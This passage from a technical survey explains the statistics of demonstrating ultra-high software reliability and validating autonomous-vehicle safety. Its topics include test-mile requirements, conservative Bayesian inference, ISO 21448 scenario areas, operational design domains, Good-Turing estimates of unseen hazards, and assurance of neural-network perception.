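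Testers usually repair the faults they find, which lowers the failure rate. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it. Butler and Finelli tried one on six experimental programs. In the first, the probability of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

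*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers first find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. In one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

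A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, so the 3/t rule applies again.

### Adding prior belief

The rule does not account for anything engineers knew before the test. Bayes' theorem lets them combine that knowledge with the test result, and Littlewood and Strigini used the theorem to work out how much the knowledge could help.

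They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand good hours therefore justify an even bet on the next thousand, and an even bet on a billion hours requires a billion hours of evidence.

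In a simple version of their model, prior belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free testing. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the system then has an even chance of running another b + t₀ hours without failure. If a company wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours and can test for 1,000, b must be 999,000, so the company has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

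A good record with earlier systems could in principle justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next system misses its target. Confirming that the first ten succeeded is also difficult, since each would need its own enormous record, and no one has found a good measure of how similar two software projects are. A careful process and a long test together justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the gain falls far short of the several orders of magnitude required.

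The even-bet result follows mathematically from a constant failure rate and the paper's way of representing ignorance. The paper's claim that other evidence cannot make up for the limits of testing is a judgement about the evidence available in 1993, and better evidence could change it.

### Not demonstrated, but perhaps achieved

A program that fails once in a million hours has a 99 per cent chance of passing a 10,000-hour test, and one that fails once in a trillion hours is almost certain to pass. The test barely distinguishes between them, so its weak result is not evidence that the better program doesn't exist. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers might reach an ultra-high reliability target, but argued that "we would not know of our achievement" until the product had been used a great deal.

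Daniels and Tudor think this view is too gloomy. The aviation software standard DO-178B, published in 1992, and its successor prescribe how to develop and check software without assigning it a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are not exceptions, because MCAS implemented its requirements.) This record is good evidence that the software has been reliable, but it came from long service, as Littlewood and Strigini had said it would have to, and was not available in 1992.

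About twenty years after writing their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found the basic message still valid and the requirements even more extreme. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while the one proposed for a British EPR needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what can be demonstrated. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it moves as technology improves. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible, but a billion more tests would not remove a doubt about whether the program checking the results can recognise late braking.

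If engineers cannot demonstrate a reliability target, they can sometimes redesign the plant so that it doesn't need one so strict. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this happened at the Sizewell B reactor, which had a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the software. A review then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. Testers later ran the software on demands representative of real use and confirmed 10⁻³ with high confidence. Confirming 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

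### How many miles for a car?

Road deaths in America are so rare per mile driven that the same arithmetic makes it hard to demonstrate that driverless cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to travel to do so. The death rate with human drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the 3/t rule driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death. At NHTSA's rate for 2025, 1.10, the distance is 272 million miles. The lower rate for the first half of 2026, 1.02, raises it to 294 million.

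This shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer, because the cars will kill some people and the test has to distinguish between two similar death tolls. Suppose driverless cars are 20 per cent safer. Over 4.9 billion miles at the 2025 rate, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. A count of 43 varies by chance by about 6.6 (its square root), and the gap of 11 is 1.645 times that, just enough for 95 per cent confidence. With the older death rate, this method gives the RAND figure of about 5 billion miles. Even then, cars that were exactly 20 per cent safer would have only about an even chance of passing, because they would cause more than 43 deaths about half the time.

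A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12 years to cover 272 million miles and more than 220 years to cover 4.9 billion. A commercial fleet of several thousand could cover the shorter distance in a year or two, but it would be carrying the public before the result was known. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

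An average death rate also omits some things people care about. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) gives the examples of negligent driving and risk that shifts from one group to another. A fleet could match the human average while killing fewer passengers and more pedestrians.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company that puts a driverless car on the road should already have reasons to think it safe. To use them in an ordinary Bayesian calculation, an assessor must turn them into a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below some bound. The assessor then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

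Bishop and colleagues developed an early version for systems like the one at Sizewell. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the shuttle's braking program fails on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands. At worst, the remaining 1 per cent is the chance that the program always fails, which makes the probability of failure on the next demand about 1 in 95. Fifty successes rule out a program that always fails, and the worst case improves to about 1 in 1,700. More successes bring it closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below, because the assessor has given no reason to expect a lower probability of failure. An assessor who also sees some chance that the program is perfect can justify a figure below 1 in 2,000.

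Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to cars. Their main example uses three numbers:

- The claim to demonstrate is a death rate no higher than p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the human rate in the RAND study.
- The company's engineering goal is ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times better.
- Before road testing, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal.

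With no deaths, the worst-case prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at ε and the other 10 per cent just above p. Among cars that fail the claim, one only slightly worse than a human driver is the most likely to get through the test without killing anyone, so it is the hardest to rule out. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of

0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)).

For this to reach 95 per cent, the odds in favour of the car must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. That requires

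n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of the RAND distance. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence in the goal, the answer is 476 million miles. The break-even point is a prior confidence of about one half.

The saving comes entirely from the assessor's prior belief. Driving 69 million miles raises confidence in the claim from 90 to 95 per cent, and the first 90 per cent must come from other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, thoroughly verified safety subsystem and the record of similar systems could together justify it. However, the prior belief is that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which would take 27 billion miles to demonstrate by driving alone. The method makes its reliance on this belief explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

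A single death changes the result considerably. By the same formula, the company would then need about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million by the classical calculation. Under what is now the worst-case prior, a good car would almost never kill anyone, so the death suggests that the car is bad. The 1.6 billion depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for events such as a burst tyre. Changing it to 10⁻¹² reduces the distance to about 920 million miles, and nobody has much evidence for either value.

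### When the hours don't count in full

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use, that each hour or demand is an independent trial, and that the system stays the same. Daniels and Tudor argue that software usually breaks these assumptions. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

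In this example, the 3/t rule holds for one copy of the program. It gives an upper limit of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is above the true rate of one failure every four years, or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. But a thousand copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours by 28 February 2020, and the rule would then give a limit some 330 times lower than the true rate. All thousand would then fail on the same day. Hours collected in parallel are not independent if every copy runs on the same date, so a large fleet can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent hours would.

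Demands can repeat one another in the same way. If the shuttle's 30,000 braking demands are only 3,000 distinct situations, each repeated ten times with trivial differences, they support a claim of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies conservative inference to this problem and treats the probability that the program fails again immediately after a failure as a separate unknown.

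Test conditions can also differ from real use in ways that seem minor. Daniels and Tudor mention that the change in operating conditions from the Ariane 4 rocket to Ariane 5 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

Even a suitable test can produce inadequate records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's driving software. A log might show four wrong decisions in 50,000 without recording whether the monitor intervened unnecessarily or failed to intervene when it should have. On the shuttle, the first error could mean braking for a plastic bag and the second could mean failing to brake for a person.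 Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to compensate for the missing detail with caution can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the log alone is not enough to determine whether braking was necessary. Better records require someone to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation, which may itself be wrong.

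### New software, old miles

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that, when a reliability claim is based on testing, the evidence applies only to the software version that produced it. Companies update driving software often. Taken literally, the rule resets the count of failure-free operation to zero with every update, even one that changes only the text on the passengers' screen.

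Zhao and colleagues' 2020 method allows partial credit. The assessor gives a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the calculation again assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles from the earlier example without a death. The new version then needs the following distance to support the same claim at 95 per cent confidence:

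| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt requires 19 million miles of driving because the old version's record can't remove that doubt. However safe the old version was, the update may have broken something, and only driving the new version can show that it didn't. In the 80 per cent row, the new version needs more miles than the old version needed from scratch. This looks paradoxical, but it happens because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, and believes only that the new version is probably no worse. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version should include that too.

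The same calculation applies when the software stays the same and the car moves to another city. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked through a change of season, in which the share of difficult driving situations falls from 14 per cent in winter to 9 per cent in summer. For an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 safe winter situations provide about as much evidence as 120 safe summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving cannot show whether summer is more dangerous. They leave to future work the case where software and conditions change together, as happens when a company updates its cars while expanding to new cities.

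Another approach is to use the trend across software versions. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars while the company kept updating the software. They found the models potentially valuable for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against basing safety decisions on such a trend. A fall in takeovers across earlier versions doesn't show that the latest update is safe.

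A company can expand in stages to limit the danger while it collects evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues that bases each stage on a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why short steps help. After ten million safe miles, an observer with no prior opinion should think there is a 50 per cent chance that the next ten million will be safe, but a 91 per cent chance that the next one million will be. Both figures assume that the car and its surroundings don't change.

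### Accelerated tests and simulation

Some systems act so rarely that testers can simulate centuries of demands quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure at the 10⁻⁹ level within about 16 months. This approach suits a reactor protection system much better than a flight computer, which already handles ten inputs a second and so would be tested no faster than it normally runs. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

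Another way to save time is to test dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correct for their true frequency. In an earlier example, the shuttle's cameras and laser scanner together miss one person in 100 in fog, and fog is present for 1 per cent of braking demands. Testers would need about 100,000 ordinary demands to see ten of these misses, but only 1,000 demands in fog. They then multiply the failure rate in fog by 0.01 to get its contribution to the overall failure rate. But the fog tests don't measure how the shuttle performs in clear weather, which makes up the other 99 per cent of demands, so they would not reveal any unknown fault that appears only in bright sunshine.

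Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show that deliberately chosen scenarios can find faults faster or more slowly than ordinary driving. Suppose testers divide 1,000 tests equally among 100 kinds of situation, and a fault causes failure in a tenth of the cases of one kind. The ten tests of that kind have a 65 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 road demands, 1,000 ordinary demands have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If it makes up a fifth of road demands, 1,000 ordinary demands are almost certain to reveal it.

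Finding more faults also doesn't necessarily make a car much safer, because some faults cause a failure only once in thousands of years. Even after covering every scenario on their list, testers don't know the remaining risk unless they know how often each kind of situation occurs on the road and how often the car fails in it.

Companies run most such tests in simulators, where miles cost little. By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and about 20 million on roads. If 10 billion simulated miles without a death counted as road miles, they would show a death rate about 37 times lower than that of human drivers. Whether they should count depends on how closely the simulator reproduces real driving conditions.

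Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a test of whether simulated results agree with real ones, and illustrates it with made-up numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. The engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the data give only 83 per cent. They improve the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000, or 2.9 per cent, and passes the test. They then run 50,000 simulated situations and estimate the rate at between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent.

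That narrow range applies to the rate in the simulator. The real rate is still uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way, because the engineers have only 500 real situations. Extra simulation can reduce this uncertainty only if they have other reasons to trust the simulator. The problem is much worse for deaths, because 500 real situations will almost certainly include none, and a simulator in which nobody can die would therefore match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot yet handle rare failures, and that engineers would also need evidence about the simulator's physics and how carefully its developers built it.

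## Environments that cannot be fully described

Simulators and closed test tracks cover only the situations that somebody has thought of, as Koopman (2018) notes in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Vehicles on real roads also meet situations that nobody anticipated. For example, a driverless shuttle might come up behind a parked milk tanker with a polished steel back. Its cameras could pick up a reflection that looks like open street, while most of its laser scanner's pulses bounce away from the scanner. The shuttle would then drive into the tanker, even though none of its parts had failed and its software had followed the specification exactly.

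### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry's standard for such cases is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification, such as not stating what the shuttle should do about a plastic bag, or in the performance, such as the scanner being unable to detect polished steel.

An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition occurs. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the environment that makes the system behave dangerously even though no part of it is broken. The tanker and the bag that makes the shuttle brake hard are both triggering conditions. In a town without polished tankers, the shuttle could run for years with the same weakness and never hit anything.

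The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the vehicle in question:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a marked crossing, and the shuttle stops | Area 2: a bag blows past, and the developers know that the shuttle brakes too hard |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered a man carrying a ladder, but the shuttle would stop for him | Area 3: nobody has considered the polished tanker, and the shuttle would hit it |

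Developers deal with a scenario in area 2 by redesigning the vehicle or restricting its use, then testing it again to show that the scenario now belongs in area 1. Scenarios in area 3 are harder to deal with because developers have to find them first. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's procedure. Developers search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then look for unknown scenarios by exploring real traffic and running test fleets for long periods. After release, they keep monitoring the vehicles, partly to check whether their estimate of residual risk was accurate.

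ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, from an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, describes the aim as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting the unknown, unsafe ones in area 3. Developers therefore do not have to empty area 3. The probability of meeting one of its scenarios matters, rather than the number of them, as with the missing accident sequences in the 1975 reactor study. Developers cannot measure what remains in area 3 by inspecting it, because a scenario leaves the area as soon as somebody discovers it.

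### Limiting where the vehicle works

A company can shrink both hazardous areas by keeping the vehicle away from difficult conditions. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times) in which the makers intend an automated system to work. The shuttle's domain might be six named streets, in daylight, without fog or snow, at up to 20 miles an hour. The company then doesn't have to show that the cameras and laser scanner can find people in fog, as long as it shows that the shuttle doesn't carry passengers in fog.

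The standard format for these descriptions, ISO 34503, has three main categories: scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that only vehicles at Level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, need no such description, because their domain is unlimited by definition.

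Any description of an environment leaves things out, so it needs a rule for whatever it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a format called OpenODD that offers two modes. The restrictive mode excludes everything the description does not mention, and the permissive mode includes it. If a shuttle's description did not mention plastic bags, the restrictive mode would put the shuttle outside its domain whenever a bag blew past. The permissive mode would require the shuttle to handle bags and everything else left unmentioned, such as escaped horses, carnival floats and polished tankers.

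The shuttle can obey the restrictive mode's ban on unlisted conditions only if it can recognize them, so this mode may be less safe than it looks. When a reflection looks like an empty street, the shuttle has no way to tell that it has met something unlisted. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) called reliable detection of this kind a serious technical problem in itself. Even listed conditions can change during a journey, as when fog rolls in while the shuttle is between stops. Perhaps for this reason, the hazard identification in ISO 21448 is explicitly not limited to the operational design domain.

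A list of conditions also does not specify what the vehicle must do in them. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) tries to address this with a catalogue of required behaviours. Such a catalogue has to cover combinations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman uses the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed pole, the vehicle should stop, let them cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the vehicle should remain stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A developer could account for each of the three items without considering this difference.

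Popov considers it infeasible to describe all operational design domains comprehensively and challenging to describe even one. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that a complete definition for a complex open world "could be an intractable task". A description can have relative completeness at best, which still gives testers something to work through.

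### How often each condition occurs

The mix of conditions in a test can change its result considerably, as Wiesbrock (2026) shows in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy will be 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent in one with 100 cats and 900 dogs, even though both tests are done correctly. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent.

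For a vehicle, the corresponding sum is

overall accident rate = Σ (share of miles driven in condition i) × (accident rate in condition i).

Suppose the shuttle has one accident per million miles in clear weather and one per 10,000 miles in fog. If fog accounts for 1 per cent of its miles, the overall rate is about two per million. If a wet autumn raises fog's share to 5 per cent, the overall rate triples to about six per million.

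Popov's statistical method separately estimates how often each condition occurs and the accident rate in that condition, and updates both estimates as the miles accumulate. The predicted accident rate can therefore rise even when a fleet has had no accidents, if the fleet has begun to meet a poorly tested condition more often. A calculation based only on total miles and total accidents would not show this increase. A company can also combine the accident rates estimated from its whole fleet with the mix of conditions that one vehicle meets, or that the company expects in a new city.

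Popov also compared the method with conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about anything the assessor has not stated. In a hypothetical fleet of five cars that each drove 100 miles without an accident, the conservative method gave a slightly more optimistic prediction than Popov's. With two accidents, its prediction was too pessimistic to be useful. These are only illustrations, and Popov invented one of the methods being compared, but they show that the worst case for a single average rate may not be the worst case when conditions differ.

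The shares are hard to obtain when conditions depend on one another. Snow is more likely in winter, for example, and low sun is impossible at noon in June. For automatic trains, Wiesbrock proposes describing the domain as a structured list of objects and properties, stating how common each property is overall, and adding simple rules for the dependencies. An algorithm then fills in the remaining probabilities and draws test cases in realistic proportions. But it cannot draw a case that the list cannot express, and Popov's sum also omits such cases. Popov asks how much risk comes from overlooked "difficult scenarios" and knows of no work that tries to answer this.

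### Ten causes or ten thousand

Koopman argues that dealing with overlooked scenarios by driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it may never make a vehicle safe enough, because how safe it becomes depends on how many different causes the incident rate is divided among.

Two hypothetical fleets each have one incident per 100,000 miles. The first has ten causes of incidents, each occurring once per million miles. The second has 10,000 causes, each occurring once per billion miles. Each fleet drives ten million miles and has about 100 incidents. Their companies then successfully fix every cause they have seen.

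| | Ten frequent causes | Ten thousand rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in ten million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different causes seen | 10 | about 99 or 100 |
| Causes still unseen | almost certainly none | about 9,900 |
| Incident rate after the repairs | almost zero | 99% of the original rate |

The second company has made ten times as many repairs, but its incident rate has barely fallen. To halve that rate, it would need to drive about 690 million miles and repair 5,000 causes. Similarly, in Koopman's larger example, a vehicle with 100,000 equally rare causes improves from one dangerous surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million after a billion test miles.

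Real fleets probably have some of both, so progress slows after the early repairs, as it does when testers repair ordinary software. Koopman expects road surprises to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many rare events add up to a large share of the total. New vehicles, costumes and road layouts also keep appearing, whereas a program's faults stay the same until somebody changes the program.

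The calculation assumes that each repair removes one cause, which can be too pessimistic. If the shuttle's engineers reprogram it to slow down wherever the scanner gets no usable return, that one change could cover polished tankers, mirrored shopfronts and flooded streets. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. The number of different repairs needed therefore matters more than the number of causes, but it is unknown.

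The assumption that every repair works is too optimistic. A company usually repairs a trained system by adding examples and retraining it, but Koopman points out that this sometimes fails, as it reportedly did when a school district tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Koopman thinks that catching enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if anyone can do it at all.

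Robotaxi companies use remote assistants to handle cases that the software cannot. According to Koopman, this requires that the vehicle detect when it needs help, that the assistant understand the scene and rarely make a mistake, and that there be enough time and control to act. The polished tanker case fails the first requirement, because a shuttle whose sensors show an empty road will not request help.

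### Estimating how much is still new

The two fleets have the same number of incidents, but their logs look different. The first log contains ten problems, each reported about ten times. The second contains about 100 problems, nearly all reported once. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to use this difference in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n,

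where n is the number of incidents so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has had 500 incidents and 40 kinds have occurred once, the chance is 40 / 500, or 8 per cent.

To derive it, let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind i. The probability that the next incident is of kind i and none of the first n was is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Summing over all kinds gives the probability that the next incident is of a new kind, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n, and the difference is negligible when n is large.

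The estimate does not require the kinds to be equally common, which is an advantage over the capture-recapture estimate for hazard lists. It gives the unseen kinds' combined share of future incidents rather than their number, but the share is more useful for safety. It also predicts how much repairs can reduce the incident rate. If the fleet with 500 incidents had one incident every 10,000 miles, and its company perfectly repaired every kind it had seen, the remaining rate would be 8 per cent of the old one, or one incident per 125,000 miles. For the fleet with 10,000 rare causes, the estimate is about 99 per cent, as it should be.

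The result is only as good as several assumptions behind it:

- The incidents are independent. If one snowstorm causes 100 similar incidents, they increase n without increasing N₁, and the estimate comes out too low.
- The mix of causes stays the same. An estimate from one city does not apply to the next, and an estimate from before a software update may not apply after it.
- The log is complete. If staff report only familiar kinds of incident, the new kinds will be missing.
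- Analysts group incidents sensibly. If they record every detail of the weather and the street, every incident is unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. If they file everything under "did not detect an object", it is zero.

With 40 single occurrences, chance could also easily move the result by two or three percentage points. Most importantly, the estimate ignores how severe the incidents are. A log of 500 scraped bumpers and hard stops may contain no deaths, and the causes of deaths may be distributed quite differently. Koopman compares this problem to studying a million lottery tickets, which would almost certainly include no grand prize winner when the odds are 1 in 292 million.

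### Splitting up the residual risk

Because severe accidents are so rare, engineers look for something more frequent to count. An accident caused by an insufficiency needs a triggering condition, then hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, then circumstances that turn the behaviour into harm. The rate of harm is therefore

(rate of triggering conditions) × (probability of hazardous behaviour, given the trigger) × (probability of harm, given the behaviour).

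Betschinske and colleagues explain how Annex C of ISO 21448 uses such factors. The annex's example is automatic emergency braking that engages when it shouldn't, causing the car behind to hit the vehicle. Its benchmark is the performance of human drivers, measured as the total distance they drive in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions.

Suppose this benchmark is one such collision per two million miles. By the 3/t rule, the company would need six million miles without one to show at 95 per cent confidence that the shuttle meets it. But not every unnecessary stop causes a collision. The annex multiplies the probabilities that harm is possible in the situation, that nobody can control it, and that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose a vehicle is following closely in 20 per cent of unnecessary stops, its driver fails to stop in time in 10 per cent of those, and half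 of the resulting collisions are severe enough to count. The combined probability is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. The shuttle may therefore make one unnecessary emergency stop per 20,000 miles, and 60,000 miles without one would be enough to show that it meets this limit.

The company can also estimate separately how often the trigger occurs and how often the shuttle brakes unnecessarily in response. If bags blow across the shuttle's path no more than once in 200 miles, it meets at most about 100 of them in 20,000 miles, so it must brake hard for no more than one bag in 100. Testers can check this by throwing bags in front of it on a closed track. The chances of error in the two estimates add up, so a company that wants 95 per cent confidence overall can aim for 97.5 per cent in each. The track test then requires about 370 bags without an unnecessary stop, which takes a few days instead of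 six million miles of driving.

The saving from the last step is smaller than it appears. Shadows, steam and drain covers can also make the shuttle brake, and all these triggers have to share the allowance of one unnecessary stop per 20,000 miles. Triggers that nobody has thought of need a share too, but testers can't reproduce them deliberately. The 60,000 miles of ordinary driving would include unnecessary stops from any cause, while the test with the bags would include only those caused by bags. A company therefore loses evidence about unknown triggers if it splits the risk by trigger, but keeps it if it splits only the consequences.

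Small risks also add up when the situations that trigger them are very frequent. Popov and colleagues modelled a car on German motorways, using drone recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles. With their settings, the car would need to respond to something, such as another vehicle's manoeuvre, about every 22 seconds, or about 1.5 million times in 9,100 hours of driving. If it detected every such situation correctly but still had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each time, its chance of at least one accident over those hours would be roughly 80 per cent.

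Betschinske and colleagues warn that these probabilities can depend on the system under test. A shuttle that brakes more gently gives the driver behind more time, so the 10 per cent figure in the example would fall. A vehicle that drives itself continuously also influences which situations it gets into. If it keeps close to parked cars, more people will step out right in front of it. The company therefore can't reuse the factors from its previous model without adjusting them, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for doing so.

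One proposed remedy is to run the new software on recordings from older vehicles, which at least measures the new software rather than the old. The company would have to show that the recordings match what the new vehicle will encounter, or the result may be biased. The people in a recording also cannot react to the new software, so even if it would have slowed down earlier, they still behave as they did in front of the old vehicle.

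Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, Bayesian statistics and these two kinds of splitting. They judged that each had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace tests in real traffic. They describe their ratings as subjective.

### Assuring learned perception

Since engineers cannot prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian, they build an argument from data. Nolte and colleagues draw on a scheme by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd that shows where such an argument is open to doubt. Engineers have to define the range of inputs, show that the data cover it in suitable proportions and are correctly labelled, and measure the network's performance on the data. They then have to show what that performance means for the safety of the whole vehicle.

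This last step is easy to get wrong because two networks with the same accuracy can differ in how safe they are. Suppose each network examines ten pictures a second and misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of them. The first network's misses are scattered, so it fails to detect a person for only a tenth of a second at a time. The second misses one person in 100 for the car's entire approach, so only the second will hit people. Nolte and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, assumes that developers have already done the safety analysis for the vehicle and doesn't explain how to connect that analysis with the measurements on the network.

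The conditions in which a network works well may also differ from the ones its designers wrote down. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) includes a picture in which a network identified street art on a building as a bus. Engineers tend to test conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, but a network may cope with rain and fail on a mural. Koopman's examples of missed objects include a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle and a person next to a lamp post. Koopman's team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction sites.

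Ryan and McDermid therefore propose working backwards from the network to find out where it works, and designing protection for the gaps. For example, engineers who knew that a network failed to detect people next to lamp posts could make the shuttle slow down near lamp posts until another sensor had checked the space. The network would then need more training only for serious gaps that the rest of the vehicle could not cover. Ryan and McDermid present this as a position, without an experiment, and say they are unsure how feasible it is.

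Developers can also add a detector that warns when an input looks unlike the training data. Detection is easiest when the input is far from anything in the data, such as a flooded road for a network trained only on dry and rainy days. Koopman points out that a damp road after rain may also be a problem, because it lies between the dry and wet examples and the network may treat it as either one. A familiar-looking picture can also be misleading, like the reflection in the tanker.

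### An old problem or a new one

Researchers disagree about whether machine learning has created a new safety problem or only made an old one more visible. Koopman, whom Nolte and colleagues quote, has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped process in which engineers write requirements at each level of a design and then test against them. Training examples replace many of those requirements, so engineers have much less to test against.

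Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that hardware safety methods such as FMEA and fault trees do not suit trained systems, because they assume that parts fail at random. Khlaaf wants developers of all AI systems to define an operational design domain. Without one, Khlaaf argues, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can evaluate its risks.

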